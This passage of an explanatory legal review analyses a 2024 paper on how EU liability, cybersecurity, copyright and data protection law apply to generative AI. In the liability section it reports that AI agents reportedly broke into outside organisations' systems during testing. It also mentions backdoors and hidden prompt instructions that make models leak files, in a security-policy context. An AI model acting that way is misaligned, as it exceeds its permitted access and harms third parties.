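# "Generative AI in EU Law" by Novelli, Casolari, Hacker, Spedicato and Floridi (2024)

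## The paper, the laws it examines and its objection to the AI Act's classes

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It runs on a large model, a network whose numerical weights developers adjust by training it on an enormous number of examples. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the European Union was still writing the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and its laws on personal data and copyright were already in place. In *Generative AI in EU Law*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) examined whether these laws could be used to address the issues generative AI raises in liability, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. They concluded that the EU "does not seem adequately prepared" and proposed changes in each area.

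### Authors, versions and method

Claudio Novelli, Federico Casolari, Giorgio Spedicato and Luciano Floridi worked at the University of Bologna, and Novelli and Floridi were also at Yale's Digital Ethics Center. Philipp Hacker worked at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). By the authors' own account, Hacker worked on all four subject areas and Novelli on all except intellectual property. Casolari also worked on liability, Floridi on privacy and Spedicato on intellectual property. Novelli and Floridi wrote the overview and the conclusion.

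Novelli and colleagues posted a preprint on 14 January 2024 and revised it three times by the middle of March. *Computer Law & Security Review* published the final version later that year, after the AI Act had become law, which explains much of the rewriting. They could now cite the article that requires model makers to respect copyright opt-outs, a requirement that was still uncertain when they wrote the preprint. They dropped a discussion of which language models counted as "foundation models", a term from the European Parliament's draft. They added an eighth data protection problem, false statements about real people. They expanded the cybersecurity section, which had covered only attacks on models and misinformation, to include an analysis of two EU security laws. They also added a passage on the paper's limitations.

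The preprint of "Generative AI in EU Law" mentions others' argument that a model might itself count as personal data, but in the journal version the authors argue this themselves, for certain circumstances.

The authors use a doctrinal method, reading statutes, proposals and court rulings to work out what follows for generative AI. They state, "No data was used." Their technical claims, such as that models leak training data, rely on other people's experiments. Their legal claims may no longer hold if a court reads the same article differently or a legislature rewrites it. The authors acknowledge this about several of the texts they discuss, which were still proposals when they wrote.

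### The laws in brief

The EU legislates mainly in two forms. A regulation binds people and companies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to pass its own law to reach it, so details can differ from one country to the next. The paper draws chiefly on these:

- The AI Act (regulation, 2024) puts duties on those who make or use AI, and the duties grow with the risk.
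- The Product Liability Directive (2024) makes producers pay for harm from defective products, software included, without proof of fault.
- The AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal that the Commission has since withdrawn, would have eased proof for people who must show fault when they sue over AI.
- The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (2016), forbids the processing of personal data without a legal ground and gives people rights over data about them.
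- The Copyright Directive (2019) allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. Lawyers call this the text and data mining exception.
- The Cyber Resilience Act (regulation, 2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products.
- The NIS2 Directive (2022) makes companies and public bodies in important sectors manage security risks and report incidents quickly.
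- The Digital Services Act (regulation, 2022) governs how online platforms deal with illegal content.

Two technical terms recur. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Memorisation means that a model retains parts of its training data and can reproduce them in its output. This raises data protection questions if the retained text is about a person and copyright questions if it comes from a novel.

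### High-risk systems and systemic-risk models

The AI Act contains two separate classifications with confusingly similar names. The first covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, and sorts them by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels, from uses that the Act bans to uses with little or no risk. The second level, high risk, matters most here and includes software that sorts CVs for recruiters or scores applicants for credit.

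The second classification, added late in the drafting, covers general-purpose models and sorts them by capability. Novelli and colleagues recount that the drafters first treated every such model as high-risk, then considered its later uses, and finally gave models a separate scheme. A CV-sorting tool is therefore a high-risk system even if it runs on a small, ordinary model, and using a model in the strictest class to write dialogue for a video game doesn't make the game a high-risk system. The distinction also matters outside the AI Act because other EU laws borrow the Act's classes.

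The European Commission's text of Article 53, current to July 2026, lists four basic duties for model providers. Article 55 adds more for providers of systemic-risk models.

| Duty of the provider | Ordinary model | Openly licensed model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
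| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it against attack | No | No | Yes |

A model counts as openly licensed only if its licence lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and its provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

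Novelli and colleagues reverse the AI Act's rules for openly licensed models. They write that providers of these models "need only meet technical documentation requirements", citing Article 53(2), but that paragraph removes both documentation duties and leaves the copyright policy and the training summary in place. The French open-source consultancy inno3 also reads it this way. Its *Open Source and AI* describes a "hybrid regime" in which open models escape much of the Act on paper but keep these two obligations. The mistake also weakens their later proposal to extend rules on disclosing evidence to all general-purpose models, on the ground that every provider, open ones included, will have records to disclose. The Act does not guarantee this for open models below the systemic-risk class.

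### The compute threshold

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* places a model in the systemic-risk class if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary additions and multiplications).

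Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate that number. Each token (a word or piece of a word) costs about two operations per parameter when the model processes it, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct the weights. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. GPT-3 would still count as a general-purpose model, because the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for that category at 10²³, as The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 ×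 (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 4 × 10²⁵, roughly four times the threshold for the presumption, so the presumption applies to it.

Novelli and colleagues object mainly that this product depends only on a model's size and the quantity of its training text. It doesn't reflect the quality of the data or the architecture, or whether the model ends up planning holidays or triaging patients. They add that several interacting models could set off cascading failures, which counting one model's operations would not reveal. They also think the threshold is in the wrong place. Models at 10²³ or 10²⁴ "can be equally risky", they write, naming GPT-3 and Google's Bard, and developers keep getting more out of smaller models, such as Mixtral 8×7B from the French company Mistral.

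The Mixtral example is the better of the two. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for any one token. By the formula above, a developer would have to train such a model on some 130 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵, more than eight times what the 405-billion-parameter model was trained on. If efficient designs like this match last year's largest models, a fixed threshold will miss them. The GPT-3 and Bard example is weaker because Novelli et al. assert equal risk without saying which risk they mean. A small model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a large one, but that harm comes from a particular use, and the Act deals with it through the high-risk class for systems. The systemic-risk class exists for dangers specific to the most capable models, and for those the amount of training is at least a sensible first filter.

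"Generative AI in EU Law" favours basing the AI Act's classes on how a model is deployed. Models used in video games, for example, could be exempt from the stricter liability rules, and the law could treat automated job interviews as riskier than help with screening CVs. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its provider often cannot know at release who will build what on it, and the same model may serve both a game studio and an employment agency.

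Defenders of the compute threshold can also argue that it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include benchmark results, the number of users and the quality or size of the training data. Data quality is one of the factors that Novelli and colleagues say the threshold omits. Compute also has a practical advantage, because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas benchmark scores require a finished model and user numbers require a released one.

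This is more reassuring if the Commission uses its other criteria, but so far it has given priority to compute. In an internal note, the Commission included a review of the compute threshold among its tasks for 2026 and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The threshold was still 10²⁵ in April 2026. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, and experts and national governments had asked for an update. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the news service MLex, reported that the Commission had not committed to one, and he expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Novelli and colleagues had feared that the class would miss dangerous small models, but by 2026 the more immediate concern was that it would include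 many ordinary models when it was meant for a few exceptional ones.

### Where the Act stands

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Most large providers use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, as their practical guide. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers and one on safety and security for those with the most advanced models. A provider may rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties, and one that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Code is weaker than a harmonised standard, a technical norm that brings a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for models, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

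The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models is small for the job, with 36 people by Stan's (2026) count in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

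The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The data part is still under negotiation. The AI part delays the duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. From December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*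 (2026).

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the legislature wasted the opportunity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she writes that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly provide more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Novelli and colleagues mostly object to gaps. The delay does little to address either objection, and it is awkward for the paper's argument that the law should focus more on how people use a model. A company that supplies the model inside a CV-sorting tool has had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the high-risk rules do not bind the company that sells the tool to employers until December 2027.

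## Liability and cybersecurity: do the rules reach generative models?

Novelli and colleagues argue that liability and cybersecurity laws both borrow the AI Act's risk classes, so a model that fits those classes badly can escape duties that legislators meant for dangerous AI. This describes the AI Liability Directive well and parts of the Cyber Resilience Act fairly well, but not the Product Liability Directive, which covers software whatever its risk class, as Novelli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

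### Two routes to compensation

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue in two ways. In a product liability claim, which the Product Liability Directive governs, the claimant has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public may expect, but not that anyone was careless. In a fault-based claim, the claimant has to show negligence or intent, under rules that differ between member states. The AI Liability Directive would have left those national rules in place, but courts could have ordered defendants to disclose evidence and presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did.

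"Generative AI in EU Law" first criticises the proposed AI Liability Directive for limiting its disclosure rule and presumption to high-risk systems, and infers that systemic-risk models would probably fall under both. That inference is wrong for disclosure. Article 1 of the proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, limits disclosure to "high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) systems", as defined in the AI Act (EU Law Analysis, 2023). The Act places systemic-risk models in a separate classification for models. The Commission updated the proposal in 2024 to match the final AI Act, and the explanatory text circulated by the Council of the EU (2024) still tied disclosure to high-risk systems.

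"Generative AI in EU Law" also understates the reach of the presumption. It applied to any AI system, but outside the high-risk class the claimant first had to convince the court that proving causation was excessively difficult.

Novelli et al. proposed extending disclosure and the presumption to all general-purpose models while exempting low-risk uses. The gap was wider than they thought, because the disclosure rule did not cover systemic-risk models either. One of them had earlier taken a narrower view, that general-purpose models should face high-risk liability only in specific high-risk uses (Hacker 2022).

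Their complaint about defect and fault is that both proposals judged these partly by compliance with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements assume that a product has a purpose, and a developer cannot list the dangers of every use of a language model. The authors would rather ask how well the developer controls the model's randomness and monitors its output. A language model gives each possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

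probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the token's score. Suppose a model has two candidates for the dose of a drug, and the wrong one scores 3 and the right one scores 1. At T = 1, the model gives the wrong dose 88% of the time. At T = 0.5, which makes the output less random, it gives the wrong dose 98% of the time. Reducing randomness makes a model more consistent, but this helps only if the top-scoring answer is correct. "Generative AI in EU Law" also recommends dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. Dropout can help a model generalise, but developers normally turn it off once training ends, so it doesn't make the choice of token less random.

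The paper's proposal to measure the uncertainty of answers would work better as a legal test. A court could ask whether a company released its model knowing that the model's answers about dosage were unreliable.

The complaint about evidence is the most persuasive of the three. Neither proposal specified what a defendant must disclose, and the AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, so the provider of an ordinary chatbot might have little to hand over. "Generative AI in EU Law" calls for a report giving the time and nature of the incident, timestamped logs of the exchange, and documentation of how the developer chose the training data. It also recommends encouraging companies to tell people about possible harm, because people can't sue over harm they don't know about. In a chatbot case, though, the user often already has the conversation, but not the exact version of the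 model, the company's hidden instructions to it or the results of its safety tests.

### A wrong dose and a false accusation

Suppose that in 2027 a company releases a chatbot. It tells Anna to take ten times the correct dose of a painkiller, and she ends up in hospital with liver damage. It also falsely tells Ben's employer that Ben stole from a previous firm, and the employer fires him.

The European Union's final Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Anna can claim because Article 5 gives natural persons a right to compensation. Article 6 covers her injury, resulting losses such as medical bills and missed wages, and her pain and suffering if national law compensates for it. Under Article 8 she can sue the chatbot's maker and, if the maker built on another company's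 defective model, that company as well. If they are outside the EU, she can sue the importer or their authorised representative. The directive exempts the developer of an open-source model supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into its product is still liable for it.

Her main difficulty is whether bad advice counts as a defective product. The Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) opens with recitals, introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret EU law. Under these recitals, software is a product even when people use it through the cloud, but information, such as the content of e-books, is not. The company would also cite a 2021 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make an Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, a defective product. Anna would reply that a newspaper only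 carries a columnist's words, whereas the chatbot's software produced the advice. She could add that, under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Her argument looks stronger, but no ruling on the new directive has settled the question.

If she gets past this, the test for a defect in Article 7 helps her, because it takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, and people foreseeably ask chatbots about medicines. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes won't protect the company by itself, because under Recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

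Anna must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, Article 9 entitles her to relevant evidence that the company holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the company to compile documents for this purpose and present them in an understandable way. Article 10 then gives her several presumptions, which the company may rebut.

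| What Anna shows | What the court presumes | Prospects in her case |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Good if it withholds test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | Defect | Poor, unless stricter rules cover the chatbot, for example as a medical device |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | Arguable for a tenfold overdose |
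| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | Good |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Good, because the recitals name machine learning as a source of difficulty |

The last presumption doesn't require the claimant to explain how the model works. But the paper's point about logs still matters, because Recital 46 treats a missing log as a breach of safety rules only where a law requires one, and the AI Act doesn't require one for an ordinary chatbot.

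Article 11 lets the company argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers have known for years that chatbots invent facts, so this defence should rarely excuse a plain falsehood. The company can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if it came from software still under the company's control, as most cloud chatbots are. The court may reduce Anna's compensation if she was also at fault, perhaps for ignoring the leaflet in the packet.

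Ben cannot use the directive to recover his salary. Article 6 covers only death and injury, damage to property and the loss of data, and Recital 24 rules out liability for pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination alone. If he develops medically recognised depression, he can claim for the illness, but not for the salary, which he lost because of the dismissal. For that he has to rely on national law, such as defamation or negligence, or on data protection law, under which a false statement about a person can itself be a breach.

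The AI Liability Directive would have covered Ben's kind of harm where national law recognised it. But a general chatbot is not a high-risk system, so he couldn't have used the directive's disclosure rule, and he would still have had to prove the company's fault. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), identifies another obstacle: a recital in the proposal excluded damage "caused by a human assessment" when the AI only supplied information, and it was Ben's employer who decided to fire him. Frattone thinks courts could have avoided this exclusion by following the Court of Justice's *Schufa* ruling on credit scores and asking whether the AI's output had substantially shaped the decision.

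Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new product rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In a country that misses the deadline, Anna couldn't enforce the directive directly against a private company and would depend on how far judges can interpret existing national law to fit it. A chatbot released before the deadline could still come under the directive if the company later replaces the model behind it, because Recital 40 treats a substantial modification through an update as a new release.

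### Hacker's study and the fight over a new law

"Generative AI in EU Law" proposes adjusting the AI Liability Directive to cover general-purpose models. Hacker (2024) went much further in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, a September 2024 study for the European Parliament's research service. He recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for all software.

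Hacker proposed a class of "high-impact" systems that would include general-purpose AI, high-risk systems, self-driving vehicles and more kinds of insurance software. If a provider broke the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models, courts would presume that the breach caused the harmful output. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* points out that a provider cannot easily know which precautions are enough when it cannot foresee every use.

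The study's proposals would also have helped Ben. According to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, they covered pure economic loss and violations of personality rights, and claimants could have obtained evidence by showing only that they had suffered harm and that an AI system was involved. LexBlog describes an option under which courts would presume that each liable company bears an equal share when several contributed to the harm. Hacker also suggested banning contracts that stop a small company from recovering its losses from the supplier of the model.

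France, Italy and Denmark were among the governments that objected to the draft in November 2024, and Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and promised to consider another proposal or approach, according to Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*. The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The announcement came shortly after the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI regulation in Paris, but Frattone notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

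The dispute returned in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted a new liability law, which the centre-right opposed. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

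Recent incidents strengthen the case for van Sparrentak's demand. Jahangir (2026) recounts in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. A European company that suffered such a break-in could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only natural persons can. An injured individual might fail too, since Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The AI Act allows fines, but these don't compensate victims.

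On the other side, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argues that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, also considers the Act sufficient for autonomous agents. Parts of the Act are not yet in force, and courts have not yet been able to apply the new product rules. Legislators who act now would be changing the rules before seeing where they fail. National fault law also still covers companies that test agents carelessly.

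ECIPE's *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* argues that insurers often cannot price no-fault liability for general-purpose software because the risk depends on what each customer does with it. This is a serious objection to the proposal by Fernandez (2023), of the Future of Life Institute, to make providers of general-purpose AI strictly liable. It is a weaker objection to the withdrawn directive, which still required fault. But if that directive were revived unchanged, its disclosure rule would still cover only high-risk systems. A narrow law on harm to outsiders during testing would fit the recent incidents better.

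### Security duties for models and products

Security rules also affect compensation, because a security flaw can make a product defective. The Cyber Resilience Act sets such rules for "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware together with the remote processing it depends on. At a minimum, the makers of all these products must assess the risks, remove known vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings and supply updates. "Important" products, such as operating systems, browsers and password managers, face stricter conformity checks before sale. "Critical" products, such as smart cards and smart meter gateways, are in the highest tier.

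Novelli and colleagues propose adding general-purpose AI to the list of important products in Annex III. The list that the EU adopted in October 2024 omits general-purpose models but includes virtual assistants for smart homes, so a language model may face the stricter checks as part of such an assistant.

"Generative AI in EU Law" compares a model to an operating system, because thousands of other products may run on it. An attacker who finds a backdoor in the model can exploit it in all of them, and one repair by the model's developer costs less than thousands of repairs by its customers. Yet the AI Act requires cybersecurity only for high-risk systems and systemic-risk models. The paper calls this limit "naïve at best" and argues for binding cybersecurity duties for every general-purpose model.

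The upstream argument is sound for a model that its developer runs centrally and can repair for everyone at once. It is weaker for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer cannot patch their copies. There is also a case for starting with the largest models. An attacker who stole one could gain capabilities that no free model offers, whereas a small developer would have to pay for security audits of a model that adds little to what anyone can download.

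The security chapter of the Code of Practice follows this reasoning. Signatories commit to protecting systemic-risk models against theft and unauthorised access, except models less capable than one already free to download. The exemption makes sense for theft, but it doesn't address the risk raised in the paper that a flaw could spread through ordinary products. A basic duty to test for and report vulnerabilities would address that risk at lower cost than the full regime for important products.

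"Generative AI in EU Law" adds that the AI Act's risk classes are a poor guide to how easily an attacker can fool a model with inputs crafted to cause errors. A low-risk chatbot may be easier to attack than a high-risk tool for vocational training. The paper proposes matching safeguards to technical features such as a model's complexity and its exposure to universal triggers, which are strings of tokens that cause errors whatever the rest of the input. Its suggestion to restrict access to trusted users would be hard to apply to a public chatbot.

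The Cyber Resilience Act also leaves a gap for services. It covers remote processing if a product needs it to function and the product's maker is responsible for developing it. The Act can therefore cover a model that runs behind its developer's own chatbot app. It may not cover a model that people reach only through a website, or one that an app maker rents from another company.

The NIS2 Directive fills part of this gap because it regulates organisations, including cloud providers. These organisations must manage risks to their networks, check the security of their direct suppliers and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. If a company offers its model through a cloud service that NIS2 covers, these duties apply. But they concern the security of the organisation's networks and services, and don't clearly require anyone to test whether a hidden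 instruction in a web page can make the model leak a user's files.

The paper describes NIS2 as a provisional agreement awaiting adoption, but the EU had adopted it in December 2022. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, though it makes the directive sound like a future remedy.

### False but lawful statements

Novelli and colleagues treat misinformation as a security problem because it can aid fraud, manipulation and cyberattacks. They propose extending the Digital Services Act to language models and requiring platforms to prevent misinformation. Under the Act, platforms must prioritise reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", which are approved expert bodies. Novelli and colleagues think this could work for chatbots too. Because much misinformation is lawful, they would extend the duty to remove content beyond illegal material.

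That proposal is hard to defend. Somebody would have to decide which lawful statements are false enough to remove, and companies facing fines would have reason to remove too much. Flagging also suits posts better than chatbots. A post stays in one place where others can report it, but a chatbot writes a new answer in a private conversation and may word it differently next time. The paper's technical suggestions, such as having a model consult reliable sources before it answers, avoid censorship because they improve answers without banning any.

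The paper doesn't mention that the Act already offers a way to deal with lawful misinformation. Once the Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, even if no single statement is illegal. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, but passing the threshold does not itself trigger these duties. They begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its decision. Even if the Commission designated the search feature, it would be unclear whether the Act covers answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web.

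## Personal data: may models be trained on it, and do they contain it?

Ben, whom a chatbot falsely accused of theft, cannot recover his lost salary under product liability law, so the GDPR matters more to him. Novelli and colleagues identify eight problems in applying it to generative AI: the legal basis for training, the legal basis for handling prompts, the duty to inform people, false statements, leaks and erasure, automated decisions, the protection of minors, and the limits on what data companies may collect and for what purposes. Much depends on whether developers may train on personal data and whether a trained model still contains it, both of which are disputed.

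### The legal basis for training

Novelli and colleagues arrive at legitimate interest by eliminating the other legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. They consider consent impracticable because a developer that copies much of the web cannot ask millions of strangers for it, and could not tell them specifically what the model will do. To rely on legitimate interest, the developer must pursue such an interest and need the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not override it.

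The authors think this balance is less likely to favour the developer of a generative model. A company that trains a narrow model and keeps it in-house reveals little about the people in the data, but a chatbot has millions of users, any of whom may receive some of the training data in an answer. People also rarely expect anyone to use their old posts in this way, which counts against the developer. Social benefit counts in the developer's favour, as do protections such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

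The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can cover training if the developer passes all three parts of the test. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the same test to data copied from websites. The EDPB suggests that developers exclude sites that structurally contain certain types of data or clearly oppose scraping, and that they limit what the model can memorise.

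In May 2025 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, went further and refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. It gave weight to the fact that the posts were public, that Meta had told users about its plan and that users could object or make their posts private. The ruling supports the view that current law already permits training, but the court decided in summary proceedings. Meta could also notify its own users, while a developer that scrapes the open web has no direct way to notify the people whose data it collects.

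Italy's data protection authority took the opposite view. In March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, partly to protect children. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million, finding among other things that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a proper legal basis. The fine was the best-known European penalty for training on personal data, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

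### Sensitive data

Article 9 prohibits the processing of data that reveal health, religion, ethnic origin and similar traits, unless an exception from a closed list applies. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that data fall under this prohibition if they allow someone to infer such a trait, whether or not the company intends to. Because machine learning can infer sensitive traits from innocuous details, Novelli and colleagues conclude that Article 9 may cover much ordinary training data. Under the same ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

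Article 9 of the GDPR has no general balancing test. Explicit consent is as impractical as ordinary consent, and the research exception does not cover commercial products. Novelli et al. therefore see an "urgent need" for a new exemption with strong safeguards, and contrast the GDPR with copyright law, which has an exception for data mining. They would base the exemption on Article 10(5) of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, which let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data was not sufficient, with limits on access, sharing and storage.

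Courts and regulators have since found some flexibility in the existing law. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that Article 9 binds search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so they need to check a link only when someone asks them to remove it. The Cologne court reasoned similarly about sensitive data on third parties in Meta's training set. The EDPB accepts in its draft that *GC and Others* can be relevant to sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident. According to Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the conditions include that the activity must resemble a search engine's and that the developer must not have collected the data intentionally.

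The comparison with search engines is weak on the most important point, because a developer cannot easily remove a sentence from a trained model, while a search engine can drop a link as soon as it accepts a request. There is therefore still a case for a clear statutory rule, though it is less urgent than it seemed in 2024.

### The exemption in the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a derogation from Article 9 for AI and a separate article confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interest. The member states in the Council at one stage rejected the second article, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, but a version returned under the Irish presidency and is in the position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the agreed text in detail.

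| Issue | Novelli and colleagues | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data collected on purpose | Exemption for socially beneficial AI, especially in medicine, education and employment | No exemption | No exemption |
| Sensitive data collected by accident | Same exemption and safeguards | Exemption if the developer takes measures to avoid collecting such data | Exemption only for incidental, residual data |
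| Sensitive data discovered later | Limits on access, sharing and storage, as in the AI Act | Remove it or, if that takes disproportionate effort, keep it out of outputs and from third parties | Delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and from third parties |
| Right to object | Developers should implement opt-outs properly | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, which a company can refuse on compelling grounds |
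| Data minimisation and transparency | Stronger protection for larger datasets, and public documents on how developers collected the data | Specific duties for AI | General GDPR duties |
| Children | Concern about age checks, but no specific training rule | Express mention in the balancing test for AI | The general balancing test, which already mentions children |

Neither text does what the authors most wanted. An exemption for accidental collection doesn't help a company that deliberately collects patient records to train a diagnostic model. Yet both texts help developers whose products have no particular social benefit. The Commission's safeguards are closer to the paper's. Europe's education unions complained in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that a leaked September draft had dropped the provisions on children, minimisation, transparency and objection. The Council later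 restored a right to object, but only the ordinary one.

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb opposes any special permission for AI. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". Noyb argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including data from people who have never been customers of an AI company. That overstates the change, because a company relying on legitimate interest would still have to pass the balancing test, as Cornelißen points out. But noyb is right that the Council's references to Article 21 and the general duty to take protective measures add little, since both apply anyway. A statute that names AI training as a legitimate interest could also lead judges to give that interest more weight.

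The right to object is a weak safeguard for scraped data. People can only object if they know that a developer holds their data, but the EDPB accepts that a scraper need not inform them individually if that would take disproportionate effort. Once training is over, the objection becomes what ztfr.eu calls "largely theoretical", because the developer has no obvious way to extract one person's contribution.

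Some governments also object to an exemption for a single technology. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia warned that it would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever tool a company uses. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria and Estonia raised the same objection, while Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, though Germany's complaints included the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

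The Parliament has no position yet and expects to settle one in February 2027. Only then can the two institutions negotiate. Ströbele Romero reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree: the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects compromises on data protection, while the centre-right Aura Salla wants real deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Until the institutions agree, developers have to rely on the current GDPR.

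### Is the model itself personal data?

If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to storing and using the model as well as to training it. Novelli and colleagues compare a model to compressed and encrypted data, and think the model may count as personal data in certain circumstances. They base their test on *Breyer* (2016), a case about a website operator that logged its visitors' changing IP addresses. The operator couldn't identify the visitors, but their internet providers could. The Court of Justice held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had legal means of identifying people with the providers' help and those means were reasonably likely to be used.

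The authors derive three steps from this:

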